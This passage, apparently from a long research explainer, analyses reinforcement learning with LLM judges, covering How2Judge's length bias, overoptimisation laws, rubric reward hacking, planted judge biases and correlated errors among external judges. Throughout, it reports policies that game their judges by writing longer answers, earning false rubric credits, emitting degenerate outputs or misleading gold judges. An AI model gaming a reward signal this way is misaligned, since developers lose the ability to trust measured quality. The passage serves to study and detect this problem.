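These are the percentages of How2Bench procedures that How2Judge passed. With 7,000 test items, the standard error of each score is about 0.6 points, so the choice of test items can't explain the gains. Qwen3-8B improved on every topic, by 5.8 points on religion at the least and 15.7 on crime and law at the most. Its final score was higher than the 46.0 that Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size, scored without this training, although Qwen3-8B had the advantage of reasoning before it answered. All three models also gained when GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro re-scored the answers,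 though in most cases by less. Scores on 12 other benchmarks changed little on average.

Chang and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the reference procedures word for word. This is simpler because it needs no judge and no sampling of answers. Each model trained once on all 100,000 examples, about 25 times as many requests as a reinforcement learning run used. Even so, the scores of all three instruction-trained models fell. Qwen3-4B dropped from 29.70 to 28.47, Qwen3-8B from 35.34 to 32.45, and Olmo 3 7B Instruct from 30.23 to 22.07. The scores of base models, which have had no instruction training, changed by between −0.3 and +1.2 points.

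They attribute the difference to the two methods' objectives. Supervised training rewards a model for matching one wording, while a procedure can pass the judge in many wordings. In the flat sale example, supervised training gives equal weight to every word of "Wait 30 days for co-owners to express their desire to purchase your share", although only the waiting matters.

But the comparison isn't like for like. The starting scores differ because the Qwen3-8B in the reinforcement learning run reasoned before answering, and the two Olmo models are different versions. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was ten times higher in supervised training. The supervised models also wrote shorter answers after training, with Olmo's average answer length falling from 102 tokens to 74, and shorter answers score lower with this judge.

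### Raising the score by writing more

Before Chang and colleagues trained any model with the judge, they noticed that its scores could rise when they rewrote procedures to be wordier while trying not to add information. They therefore asked every tested model for one concise sentence per step and showed it three examples of the right length. This brought answers closer to the length of the references, which average 97 tokens, but lengths still varied somewhat.

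In their regression on seven models' answers, each extra step was linked to lower odds of passing (the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing). At a given number of steps, the odds were about 1.5% higher for each additional percentage point of length relative to the reference. This compounds, so an answer 10 points longer has odds about 16% higher (1.015¹⁰ = 1.16). The increase was similar for all seven models, ranging from 1.2% to 1.8% per point.

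GRPO can turn such a small preference into a large change in behaviour. Suppose half the answers in many groups are 0.9 times the reference length and 30% of them pass. If the other half are 1.1 times the reference length and otherwise similar, the measured effect implies that about 37% of them pass. The longer answers therefore get higher advantages on average, and the policy starts to write longer answers. The longest answers in the next groups again do best, so length can keep growing even if the policy has no plan to exploit the judge.

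Chang and colleagues saw roughly this in preliminary runs without the length reward. Qwen3-4B's answers grew to 1.34 times the reference length and its score rose to 54.41, while Qwen3-8B's grew to 1.53 times and its score rose to 67.00. At 1.53 times the reference length, an answer for the flat sale, which has a 66-word reference, would be about 100 words long. By score alone, an 8-billion-parameter model had overtaken Claude 4.5 Opus, at 64.26, and nearly caught up with GPT 5, at 67.99. They didn't run the experiment for Olmo.

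Chang and colleagues attribute the higher scores to length, and their regression can be used to check whether the size of the effect fits. Qwen3-8B scored 48.62 with the length reward, which is odds of 0.946. Without that reward, its answers were longer by about 54 percentage points of the reference length. The regression multiplies the odds of passing by 1.015 for each point, so the predicted odds are 0.946 × 1.015⁵⁴ = 2.11, or a pass rate of about 68%. The same calculation for Qwen3-4B, whose answers were 33 points longer, gives about 56%.

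| Model | Score with length reward | Score without it | Score predicted from the extra length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.52 | 54.41 | about 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.62 | 67.00 | about 68 |

Length alone could therefore account for the whole difference between the two kinds of run, but this is an extrapolation from a correlation. The regression used answers from models that had been told to be concise, and probably few of those were as long as the average answer in the runs without the length reward. The calculation also treats all of a model's answers as having the average length.

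The correlation also doesn't separate the judge's bias from real improvement. Giving the temperatures and times for a laboratory procedure takes more words than "appropriate cycling conditions", and the longer version is better, so some of the additional passes may have been deserved. The experiment with wordier rewrites suggests that not all of them were, but Chang and colleagues don't report how much those rewrites raised the scores. Their re-scoring with GPT 5 and Gemini covered only the runs with the length reward. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of the same problem in training on factual questions, where a weaker judge may accept answers that are very long but wrong.

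How2Judge's instructions may add to the problem, because omissions and severe vagueness count as failures but practical additions usually don't. A model that writes more can therefore cover more of the reference with little risk of adding something harmful. Penalising padding might reduce the gain from writing more, but the judge would have to distinguish padding from useful detail.

By the same arithmetic, supervised fine-tuning may not have made the procedures any worse. It taught the models to write more tersely, and the judge gives terse answers lower scores. If only the length of their answers had changed, Qwen3-4B's score would have fallen to about 28, Qwen3-8B's to about 30 and Olmo's to about 22. The actual scores were 28.5, 32.5 and 22.1.

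By contrast, length can't explain most of the gains in the main reinforcement learning runs. Average answers would have had to grow by 28 to 38% of the reference length to produce those gains at the measured rate. After training, answers averaged 1.01, 1.00 and 0.94 times the reference length, so they would have had to start at 0.6 to 0.7 times. But in the supervised experiment, the same Qwen models and the related Olmo model started at 0.92 to 1.04 times. Qwen3-4B may have gained about 3 of its 13 points by writing slightly longer answers.

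The length reward works because long answers lose more reward for their length than they gain from a higher chance of passing. Writing 1.53 times the reference length would raise Qwen3-8B's chance of passing by about 0.19, according to the regression, but lower its length reward by 0.87. However, if the web page behind a reference was terse, a sound procedure with more detail also loses points. The policy can't anticipate this because it sees only the number of steps and the three examples, not the reference.

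The judge still gives higher scores to longer answers. The length reward is constant between 0.8 and 1.2 times the reference length, so the policy can add words within that band without reducing it. By the same calculation, lengthening answers from 1.0 to 1.2 times the reference would raise Qwen3-4B's score from 43.5 to about 51. The trained models didn't exploit this, perhaps because a policy that has to guess the reference's length is least likely to miss the band if it aims for the middle.

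## How a model in training exploits the errors of one judge

Length is only one of the features that can raise a judge's score without improving the answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score for an answer y as a sum of three parts:

score(y) = quality(y) + bias(y) + noise

A judge's score combines the quality of the answer, which the developers want to improve, with bias and noise. Bias is what the judge adds or takes away because of some other feature of the answer, such as its length or a confident tone. Noise varies at random from one judgment to the next. Training can raise the average score by improving quality or increasing bias, but not through noise, because no way of writing makes random errors in its favor more likely. Wang and colleagues use the term reward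 hacking when average bias rises while average quality stays flat or falls.

### Two explanations for the same gain

When a judge only passes or fails procedures, bias and noise both appear as wrong verdicts. The earlier example of a pass rate rising from 32% to 44% used round numbers, but the same arithmetic works with How2Judge's measured error rates. If it passed 81.4% of Qwen3-4B's sound procedures and 20.4% of the faulty ones, about 16% were sound before training. The rise from 30.29% to 43.52% then has two extreme explanations:

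| | Before training | After, if the judge's error rates stayed the same | After, if the procedures did not improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound procedures | 16% | 38% | 16% |
| Faulty procedures that pass | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| Pass rate | 30.3% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Passes that are wrong | 56% | 29% | 70% |

If the judge's error rates had not changed, the share of sound procedures would have risen by 22 points. The pass rate would have risen by only 13 points because each new sound procedure would have replaced a faulty one that already had a 20% chance of passing. If the procedures had not improved at all, the judge would have to miss about a fifth of the faulty procedures it used to catch to produce the same rise in the pass rate.

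This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate, because the error rates come from a small sample of other models' procedures. The 95% interval for the false-pass rate runs from 12% to 28%. The share of sound procedures before training would be 26% if the false-pass rate were 12%, and 4% if it were 28%.

A judge's false-pass rate can change by that much. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards. In one of them, a judge rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Nobody had trained the stronger model against that judge, so its wrong answers were presumably just harder to spot. How2Judge should be less vulnerable to this problem because it has reference answers, which that judge lacked.

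### Errors that a model can learn to cause

Gupta and Joshi call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on some feature of the answer. Suppose How2Judge passed one in five faulty procedures for the flat sale at random. The ones it passed would have nothing in common, so over many groups GRPO wouldn't reinforce any particular fault. But if the judge passed every faulty procedure that ended with "the transfer is now legally complete", that sentence would be more common in procedures that passed than in those that failed, and training would make the model write it more often.

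With random errors, the training signal still points in the right direction but is weaker. Subtracting the group's mean reward leaves the signal multiplied by

1 − (share of faulty answers that pass) − (share of sound answers that fail)

For How2Judge this is 1 − 0.204 − 0.186 = 0.61, so if all its errors were random, a policy would learn at roughly 61% of the normal speed, ignoring the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

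Models can learn from a noisy reward. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the mathematics questions used in training. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But this tolerance varies between models, and Llama 3.1 8B's performance collapsed when the researchers reversed 30% of its rewards.

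Systematic errors can do far more damage. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested them by deliberately adding faults to a program that checked arithmetic answers. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy was 85.6% with a correct checker. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%. When it accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this harm, because the policy gained too little from using it. The damage depended on the extra reward from the trigger multiplied by how often the untrained model already produced it. The paper concludes that a checker's overall error rate is a poor predictor of how training will go.

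Real judges have similar weaknesses. In another study in the survey, a policy trained against a language-model judge came to answer with only the words "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. The format and length rewards in *How2Everything* would discourage such answers. A two-word answer that How2Judge wrongly passed would get a total reward of about 1, while a faulty procedure with the right number of steps and the right length gets 2. But these rewards don't protect against a faulty procedure that looks normal and contains something that raises the judge's score.

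### Why true quality can peak and then fall

Researchers need a measure of true quality throughout training to see when a policy stops improving and starts exploiting the judge. Human ratings would be too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then trained a policy to raise a proxy's score and checked its answers with the gold model.

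At first both scores rose. Later the gold score peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the untrained model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the policy's answers have moved from those of the untrained model. Setting the slope of the curve to zero puts the peak at

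d = e^(α/β − 1)

The curve returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times the distance at which it peaks. If the formula still holds that far out, a policy that moves that far will have lost everything it gained.

Larger proxies had about the same α but a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Policy size mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

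Noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, and both follow normal distributions. Each additional point of proxy score then predicts an increase in true quality of

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise variance is a third of the quality variance, a policy gains 0.75 points of quality for each point it gains in proxy score. The proxy score overstates the improvement, but answers still get better as the score rises.

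Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because the policy starts to write answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers might always be better in the proxy's training data. The proxy would then learn to reward length, even in answers much longer than any it has seen, where extra words no longer help. They did not test this explanation separately. The same explanation could apply to How2Judge, which learned from the procedures of 14 models. None of those models had trained against it, so a policy that has done so for hundreds of steps may write procedures unlike any of the judge's training examples.

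More training data for the proxy helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence, or d² in the earlier formula. Once K is about as large as log M, moving the policy further doesn't improve it and may make it worse. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which doubles the useful KL divergence but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested this by selecting or reweighting the answers of a fixed model, so the exact relationship may differ when reinforcement learning changes the model.

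The pattern also appears when the judges are language models. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with small judges that had learned from a larger gold judge. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, their scores kept rising while the gold judge's began to fall. When the small judges reasoned first, as How2Judge does, the gold judge's scores stayed high, but this was because the policies had learned to write answers that misled the gold judge too.

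### Wrong credits under a weak and a strong judge

Average scores don't show which verdicts a policy is exploiting, so Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked at individual criteria in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The team, at the AI company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions, with a separate rubric for each question. In each subject, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, both from OpenAI, and changed nothing else. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which wasn't used in training, applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

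On answers from the untrained model, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Most of the weak judge's errors were false passes, which made up 10% of its verdicts in medicine and 20% in science. False passes made up about 5% of the strong judge's verdicts in each subject.

To measure how much of a policy's progress came from such errors, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate:

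exploitation rate = Σ w·N·U / Σ w·N

The sums cover all the criteria for 300 test questions, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. U is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion. For example, suppose a policy newly earns the 5 points for the waiting period and the 1 point for the receipt in the flat sale rubric, but all three panel members find no waiting period in the answer. The exploitation rate is then 5/6, or 83%.

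Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These rates are probably underestimates, because a credit counts as wrong only if every panel member rejects it.

The rise in the rate of wrong credits is better evidence of exploitation than its starting level. Some verdicts switch by chance, so a criterion that has just switched from unmet to met is unusually likely to have been misjudged, even if the policy hasn't changed. The rate can also rise when a policy runs out of real improvements, but that can't fully explain the rise in these runs, because the number of wrong credits grew too.

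The panel's score for the medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The weak judge's score was still near its peak at the end of training, so a developer who watched only that score would have had no reason to stop.

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, showed a similar peak. Mahmoud and colleagues tested both medical policies on the same 1,000 examples, with GPT-4.1 as the grader:

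| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the policy had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450, although the figure in the paper's text is 25%. It was still well above its starting point, so the decline was much milder than the collapses in the arithmetic experiments. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, and HealthBench also relies on a language model to apply a rubric. However, the panel and HealthBench used different questions, rubrics and graders, and scores on both peaked under the weak judge.

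These runs were much longer than those in *How2Everything*. Five passes through 12,519 medical questions, with 16 answers per question on each pass, produce about a million answers, compared with about 32,000 in one *How2Everything* run. The number of answers is only a rough guide to how much a policy has changed, but the shorter runs may have ended before much exploitation could develop.

Using a larger policy didn't prevent the exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave the larger models' answers higher scores, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. This fits Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that the amount of overoptimisation hardly depends on policy size.

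### How judges come to give wrong credits

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three types. The examples here are invented to show what each type could look like in a procedure:

| Type of error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | Tells the seller to notify every co-owner and state the price | "Notify every co-owner that you intend to sell." |
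| The judge fills in something the answer leaves out | 34.6% | Tells the reader to shut off the water before removing the tap | "Once the pipes are dry, unscrew the old tap." |
| The answer has something related but different | 29.4% | Tells the reader to check with a tester that the circuit is dead | "Wear insulated gloves when working near wires." |

All three answers sound reasonable, and a hurried reader might accept them too. A policy can also easily find such answers by chance, since it only has to mention the right subject without getting the details right.

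The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. A stronger judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often. However, language models sorted the errors, and GPT-5.4, which described each error, was also on the panel that had identified it. A stronger judge also can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found this separate problem when they compared the rubric-based scores with those of judges that had no rubric.

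How2Judge doesn't score separate criteria, but it can make similar mistakes. It passed a laboratory procedure that called for "appropriate cycling conditions", which mentions the right subject but gives no temperatures or times. If many such vague steps pass, a policy could learn to write them instead of steps with exact values.

### Planting a known bias in the judge

A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it started. Wang and colleagues therefore added a bias of their own choosing. In their training environment, CHERRL, the reward is

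reward = clean score + 0.5 · b

One judge applies the rubric and gives the clean score, from 0 to 1. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 if it doesn't. The policy is trained only on the total, but the researchers can track the two parts separately. The clean judge may also have biases, but on a sample of answers from 24 training steps, its scores differed from human scores by only 0.095 on average.

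Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of tasks, the instruction-following requests in VerInstruct and the medical conversations in HealthBench. For each set they tried four features, one at a time:

- **Wording:** a favoured word or phrase, such as "empower" or "feel free".
- **Tone:** a warm or reassuring closing remark.
- **Format:** a fixed structure, such as exactly three sections.
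- **Self-praise:** a statement that the answer is good or meets the user's needs.

They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which two measures passed set thresholds: the average gap between the reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common date. In four of the six runs where exploitation occurred, the earliest and latest dates were at most 14 steps apart. For format on VerInstruct, they were 142 steps apart because the policy adopted the structure gradually.

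| Feature | Start on VerInstruct | Odds ratio | Start on HealthBench | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Step 116 | 1.09 | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Tone | None | – | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Format | Step 301 | 0.86 | None | – |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 | Step 460 | 0.57 |

In the six runs with a start date, the reward kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell.

Wang and colleagues explain the different start times with the odds ratio, which compares how common a feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began. For example, if 10% of good answers and 17% of bad ones contained self-praise, the odds would be 0.10/0.90 = 0.11 and 0.17/0.83 = 0.20, for a ratio of about 0.54. A feature with a ratio near 1 is about as common in good answers as in bad ones, so training towards better answers doesn't suppress it. When the ratio is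 well below 1, training on the clean score discourages the feature, and the bonus takes longer to overcome that effect.

The explanation fits self-praise well, but the evidence for the other features is weaker because there are only six runs and most of the other ratios are close together. Wang and colleagues also repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 instead of 0.5. With both bonuses, format on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than wording on HealthBench, but the model began exploiting it more than 180 steps later. The two settings involve different tasks, so the comparison isn't decisive, but the odds ratio clearly isn't the only factor. It also doesn't account for how often the model initially uses a feature, which was important in the arithmetic experiments.

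Exploitation began earlier when the bonus was larger. For wording on HealthBench, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0. Even the smallest bonus was equal to almost a third of a perfect clean score. Most natural biases are probably much smaller, so exploitation of a real judge might take longer to appear.

How quickly a feature spread after that depended on how easily the model could produce it. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the wording 100% of the time, the tone 99%, self-praise 95% and the format only 66%. Format was also the only exploited feature that spread slowly. Its share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus.

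The policy never exploited the tone bonus on VerInstruct or the format bonus on HealthBench. The tone bonus was the same size on both sets of tasks, and the policy had begun to exploit it on HealthBench by step 68. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy didn't have time to find the other two bonuses because warm closings are rare in answers to VerInstruct requests and rigid structures are rare in medical answers. They haven't tested this with longer runs, but GRPO can't reinforce a feature that none of the answers in a group has. How2Judge's bias toward longer answers was much easier to find, because almost any group of eight procedures includes some that are longer than others.

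## Re-scoring the trained model with external judges

If a policy has learned to exploit mistakes that only How2Judge makes, its scores from a different judge should improve less. Chang and colleagues therefore had two *external judges*, GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, re-score the procedures that each model wrote before and after training. External judges take no part in training and only check the result. GPT 5 is less external than Gemini 2.5 Pro, because How2Judge had learned from GPT 5's verdicts.

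### The same gains under three judges

All three models improved under all three judges:

| Model | Judge | Before | After | Gain in points | Share of How2Judge's gain | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | How2Judge | 30.29 | 43.52 | 13.23 | – | 1.77 |
| | GPT 5 | 27.13 | 36.28 | 9.15 | 69% | 1.53 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.66 | 24.83 | 9.17 | 69% | 1.78 |
| Qwen3-8B | How2Judge | 38.52 | 48.62 | 10.10 | – | 1.51 |
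| | GPT 5 | 32.63 | 41.39 | 8.76 | 87% | 1.46 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.10 | 28.13 | 8.03 | 80% | 1.56 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | How2Judge | 27.30 | 37.89 | 10.59 | – | 1.62 |
| | GPT 5 | 20.63 | 31.71 | 11.09 | 105% | 1.79 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.53 | 20.30 | 6.77 | 64% | 1.63 |

The last two columns are calculated from the scores, and one gain differs by 0.01 from the subtraction because of rounding.

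With 7,000 test items, the standard error of each external gain is at most 0.8 points, and all six gains are more than ten standard errors from zero, so the choice of test items can't explain them. But these standard errors don't include variation between training runs, and Chang and colleagues report only one main run per model.

A stricter judge can record a smaller gain in points for the same improvement in quality, and Gemini passes only about half as many procedures as How2Judge. Its 64% for Olmo therefore doesn't show that a third of the gain was false. Suppose each judge passes every procedure above a certain level of quality, and training makes all procedures a little better. The number of new passes depends on how many procedures were just below the judge's level. How2Judge's level is closer to the middle of the range, where there are many procedures, and Gemini's is near the top,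 where there are few.

The odds ratio corrects for this. It compares the odds of passing after training with the odds before:

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p₀ and p₁ are the pass rates before and after training. If quality follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve much like the normal, a uniform improvement multiplies the odds of passing by the same factor for a strict judge and a lenient one. For Qwen3-4B, the odds rose from 0.435 to 0.771 under How2Judge, a factor of 1.77, and from 0.186 to 0.330 under Gemini, a factor of 1.78. The two judges' ratios are also close for the other models. Multiplying Gemini's starting odds for Olmo by How2Judge's ratio predicts a final score of 20.3%, the score Gemini gave.

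Gemini's gains are larger on a third scale, the percentage increase over the starting score. Qwen3-4B's score rose by 44% of its starting value under How2Judge and by 59% under Gemini. So Gemini's gain can look smaller than How2Judge's, equal to it or larger, depending on the scale. The odds ratio is the most sensible of the three if the judges differ mainly in strictness, but that can't be confirmed from the totals, which are all that Chang and colleagues report. After training, How2Judge passed about 926 more of Qwen3-4B's procedures than before, and Gemini about 642 more. A stronger check would be to count how many of the procedures that newly passed How2Judge also passed Gemini.

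A stricter judge can show a larger gain in points. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) improved a research assistant by rewriting its instructions, using judges from one company for the reward. On 12 test tasks, the gain was 0.069 with those judges and 0.129 with Claude Opus 4.8, which was stricter where they disagreed. Twelve tasks are too few to say much about the size of the difference.

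### GPT 5's smaller gain for Qwen3-4B

Strictness explains less about GPT 5, whose scores are only 3 to 7 points below How2Judge's before training. If GPT 5's odds for Qwen3-4B had risen by How2Judge's factor of 1.77, the final score would have been 39.8%, but it was 36.3%. That gap is about three standard errors, so the choice of test items is unlikely to explain it. For Qwen3-8B, GPT 5's score was 0.9 points below the prediction, which could easily be chance, and for Olmo it was 2.0 points above.

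The human labels offer another way to compare the two judges. On the 200 labelled procedures, GPT 5 passed 82.4% of the sound ones and 16.3% of the faulty ones, compared with 81.4% and 20.4% for How2Judge. If those rates applied to the trained models, each additional percentage point of sound procedures would raise GPT 5's score by 0.66 points and How2Judge's by 0.61. GPT 5 should then have shown slightly larger gains than How2Judge. Working backwards from the scores gives these shares of sound procedures:

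| Model | Implied by How2Judge's scores | Implied by GPT 5's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16% → 38% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% → 46% | 25% → 38% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 11% → 29% | 7% → 23% |

For Qwen3-4B, the two judges imply the same share before training, but shares 8 points apart afterwards. If GPT 5's figure of 30% is right, How2Judge's false-pass rate on this model rose from 20% to about 27% during training. The rate would have stayed at 20% if the whole gain were real and risen to 36% if none of it were. On this reading, most of the improvement was real, but a substantial part came from How2Judge making more false passes.

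These figures are rough because the error rates come from a small sample of other models' procedures. Length may also account for some of the gap. Qwen3-4B probably gained about 3 of its 13 points by writing slightly longer answers, and GPT 5 may reward length less than How2Judge does. Gemini's scores don't support the idea that Qwen3-4B's gain was inflated, since they give it as high an odds ratio as How2Judge's scores do.

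### How far the judges' errors overlap

An external judge can expose the training judge's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many fully independent judges the panel was worth:

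n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With φ = 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost always have been right when they all agreed. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel.

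The same formula applies to How2Judge and GPT 5. On the human-labelled procedures, How2Judge made 39 errors and GPT 5 made 34, and they shared 27 of them. If their errors were unrelated, they would have shared about 7. The correlation between their errors is 0.68, so the two judges together are equivalent to only 2 / 1.68 ≈ 1.2 independent judges. Re-scoring with GPT 5 can reveal faults that only How2Judge misses, but it can do little to expose a policy that has learned to exploit mistakes GPT 5 also makes.

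Gemini 2.5 Pro is the better check. Chang and colleagues don't report how often its errors coincide with How2Judge's, but if the two judges' errors were as correlated as the average in Kohli's panel, together they would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

Choosing a judge from another company reduces the overlap between its errors and the training judge's, but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas picking at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. Stronger external judges may therefore make fewer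 errors but share more of the errors they do make. When the study used the models to judge one another's answers, they overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given that answer too.

More recent models still have this problem. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of essays, conversations and other answers that people had rated. They also tested Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing out its reasoning. On all seven sets with graded ratings, the judges agreed more with one another than with people. On one set of chatbot answers, agreement averaged 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The language models also repeated 96% of the errors that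 Jev had been most confident about, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Replacing the language models with each company's higher-priced model made little difference.

Rao and Callison-Burch mention another possible cause of this pattern. The human raters worked from each benchmark's original instructions, while all the judges used the researchers' version of the criteria, which may have left out conventions that the raters followed. Chang and colleagues' three judges also share a prompt and a set of reference procedures. If a reference omits an important step, all three will probably pass answers that omit it, however different the models are.

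### Judges that favour related models

How2Judge is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen 3 8B, and two of the three policies are also Qwen 3 models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that judges favour models that make the same mistakes as they do. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. After controlling for the models' true accuracy, each judge still gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

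Favouritism of this kind need not distort a gain. If How2Judge always adds 3 points to a Qwen model's score, the extra points cancel when the scores before and after training are compared. Favouritism would distort the gain if training made the policy more like the judge, or if a Qwen policy more easily learned to make errors that a Qwen judge misses. GPT 5's odds ratios are lower than How2Judge's for both Qwen models and higher for Olmo, as such an effect would produce. But only the gap for Qwen3-4B is clearly larger than chance would explain, and Gemini's odds ratios don't show this pattern. How2Judge is also given a reference procedure, which should make its scores depend less on its own factual errors.

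*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains a model to act as a caregiver, also uses a Qwen policy and a Qwen training judge. It used Claude Opus 4.7 for the main evaluation and DeepSeek-V3.2 to re-score the final model, in case the policy had picked up a style that Qwen judges score highly.

GPT 5 has a less direct connection to the policies, because they learned from How2Judge's verdicts and How2Judge had learned from GPT 5's. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether judges favour models trained on data from a related model. They trained one copy of Mistral 7B on answers written by GPT-4o and another on answers by Gemini 1.5, then had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 compare the two. For each copy, they measured how far its own teacher's win rate for it exceeded the average of the two judges' win rates, as a percentage of that average. Several variations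 show how much the training method and the relationship matter:

| Training data and judge | Average bias |
|---|---|
| Answers written by the judge itself | 23.6% |
| Answers written by a model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Answers written by a close relative of the judge | 8.9% |
| The judge's choices between pairs of answers | 5.2% |

The policies in *How2Everything* are most like the last case, since they never saw text written by GPT 5 and learned only from pass-or-fail verdicts. Li and colleagues didn't test a chain of two judges with this kind of training, but a small bias seems more likely than a large one. The bias they measured also fell by about half when they rewrote the answers to remove differences in style, and one-sentence steps leave little room for style. If GPT 5 favoured the trained policies, its odds ratios should be consistently higher than Gemini's,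 but they are higher only for Olmo.

A policy can also learn to write answers that mislead judges with no direct role in its training. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, answers that misled the gold judge also got high scores from GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark. Two external judges may therefore both be wrong when they agree that a policy has improved, so researchers still need to read some of the answers.

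### A stable ranking says little about gains

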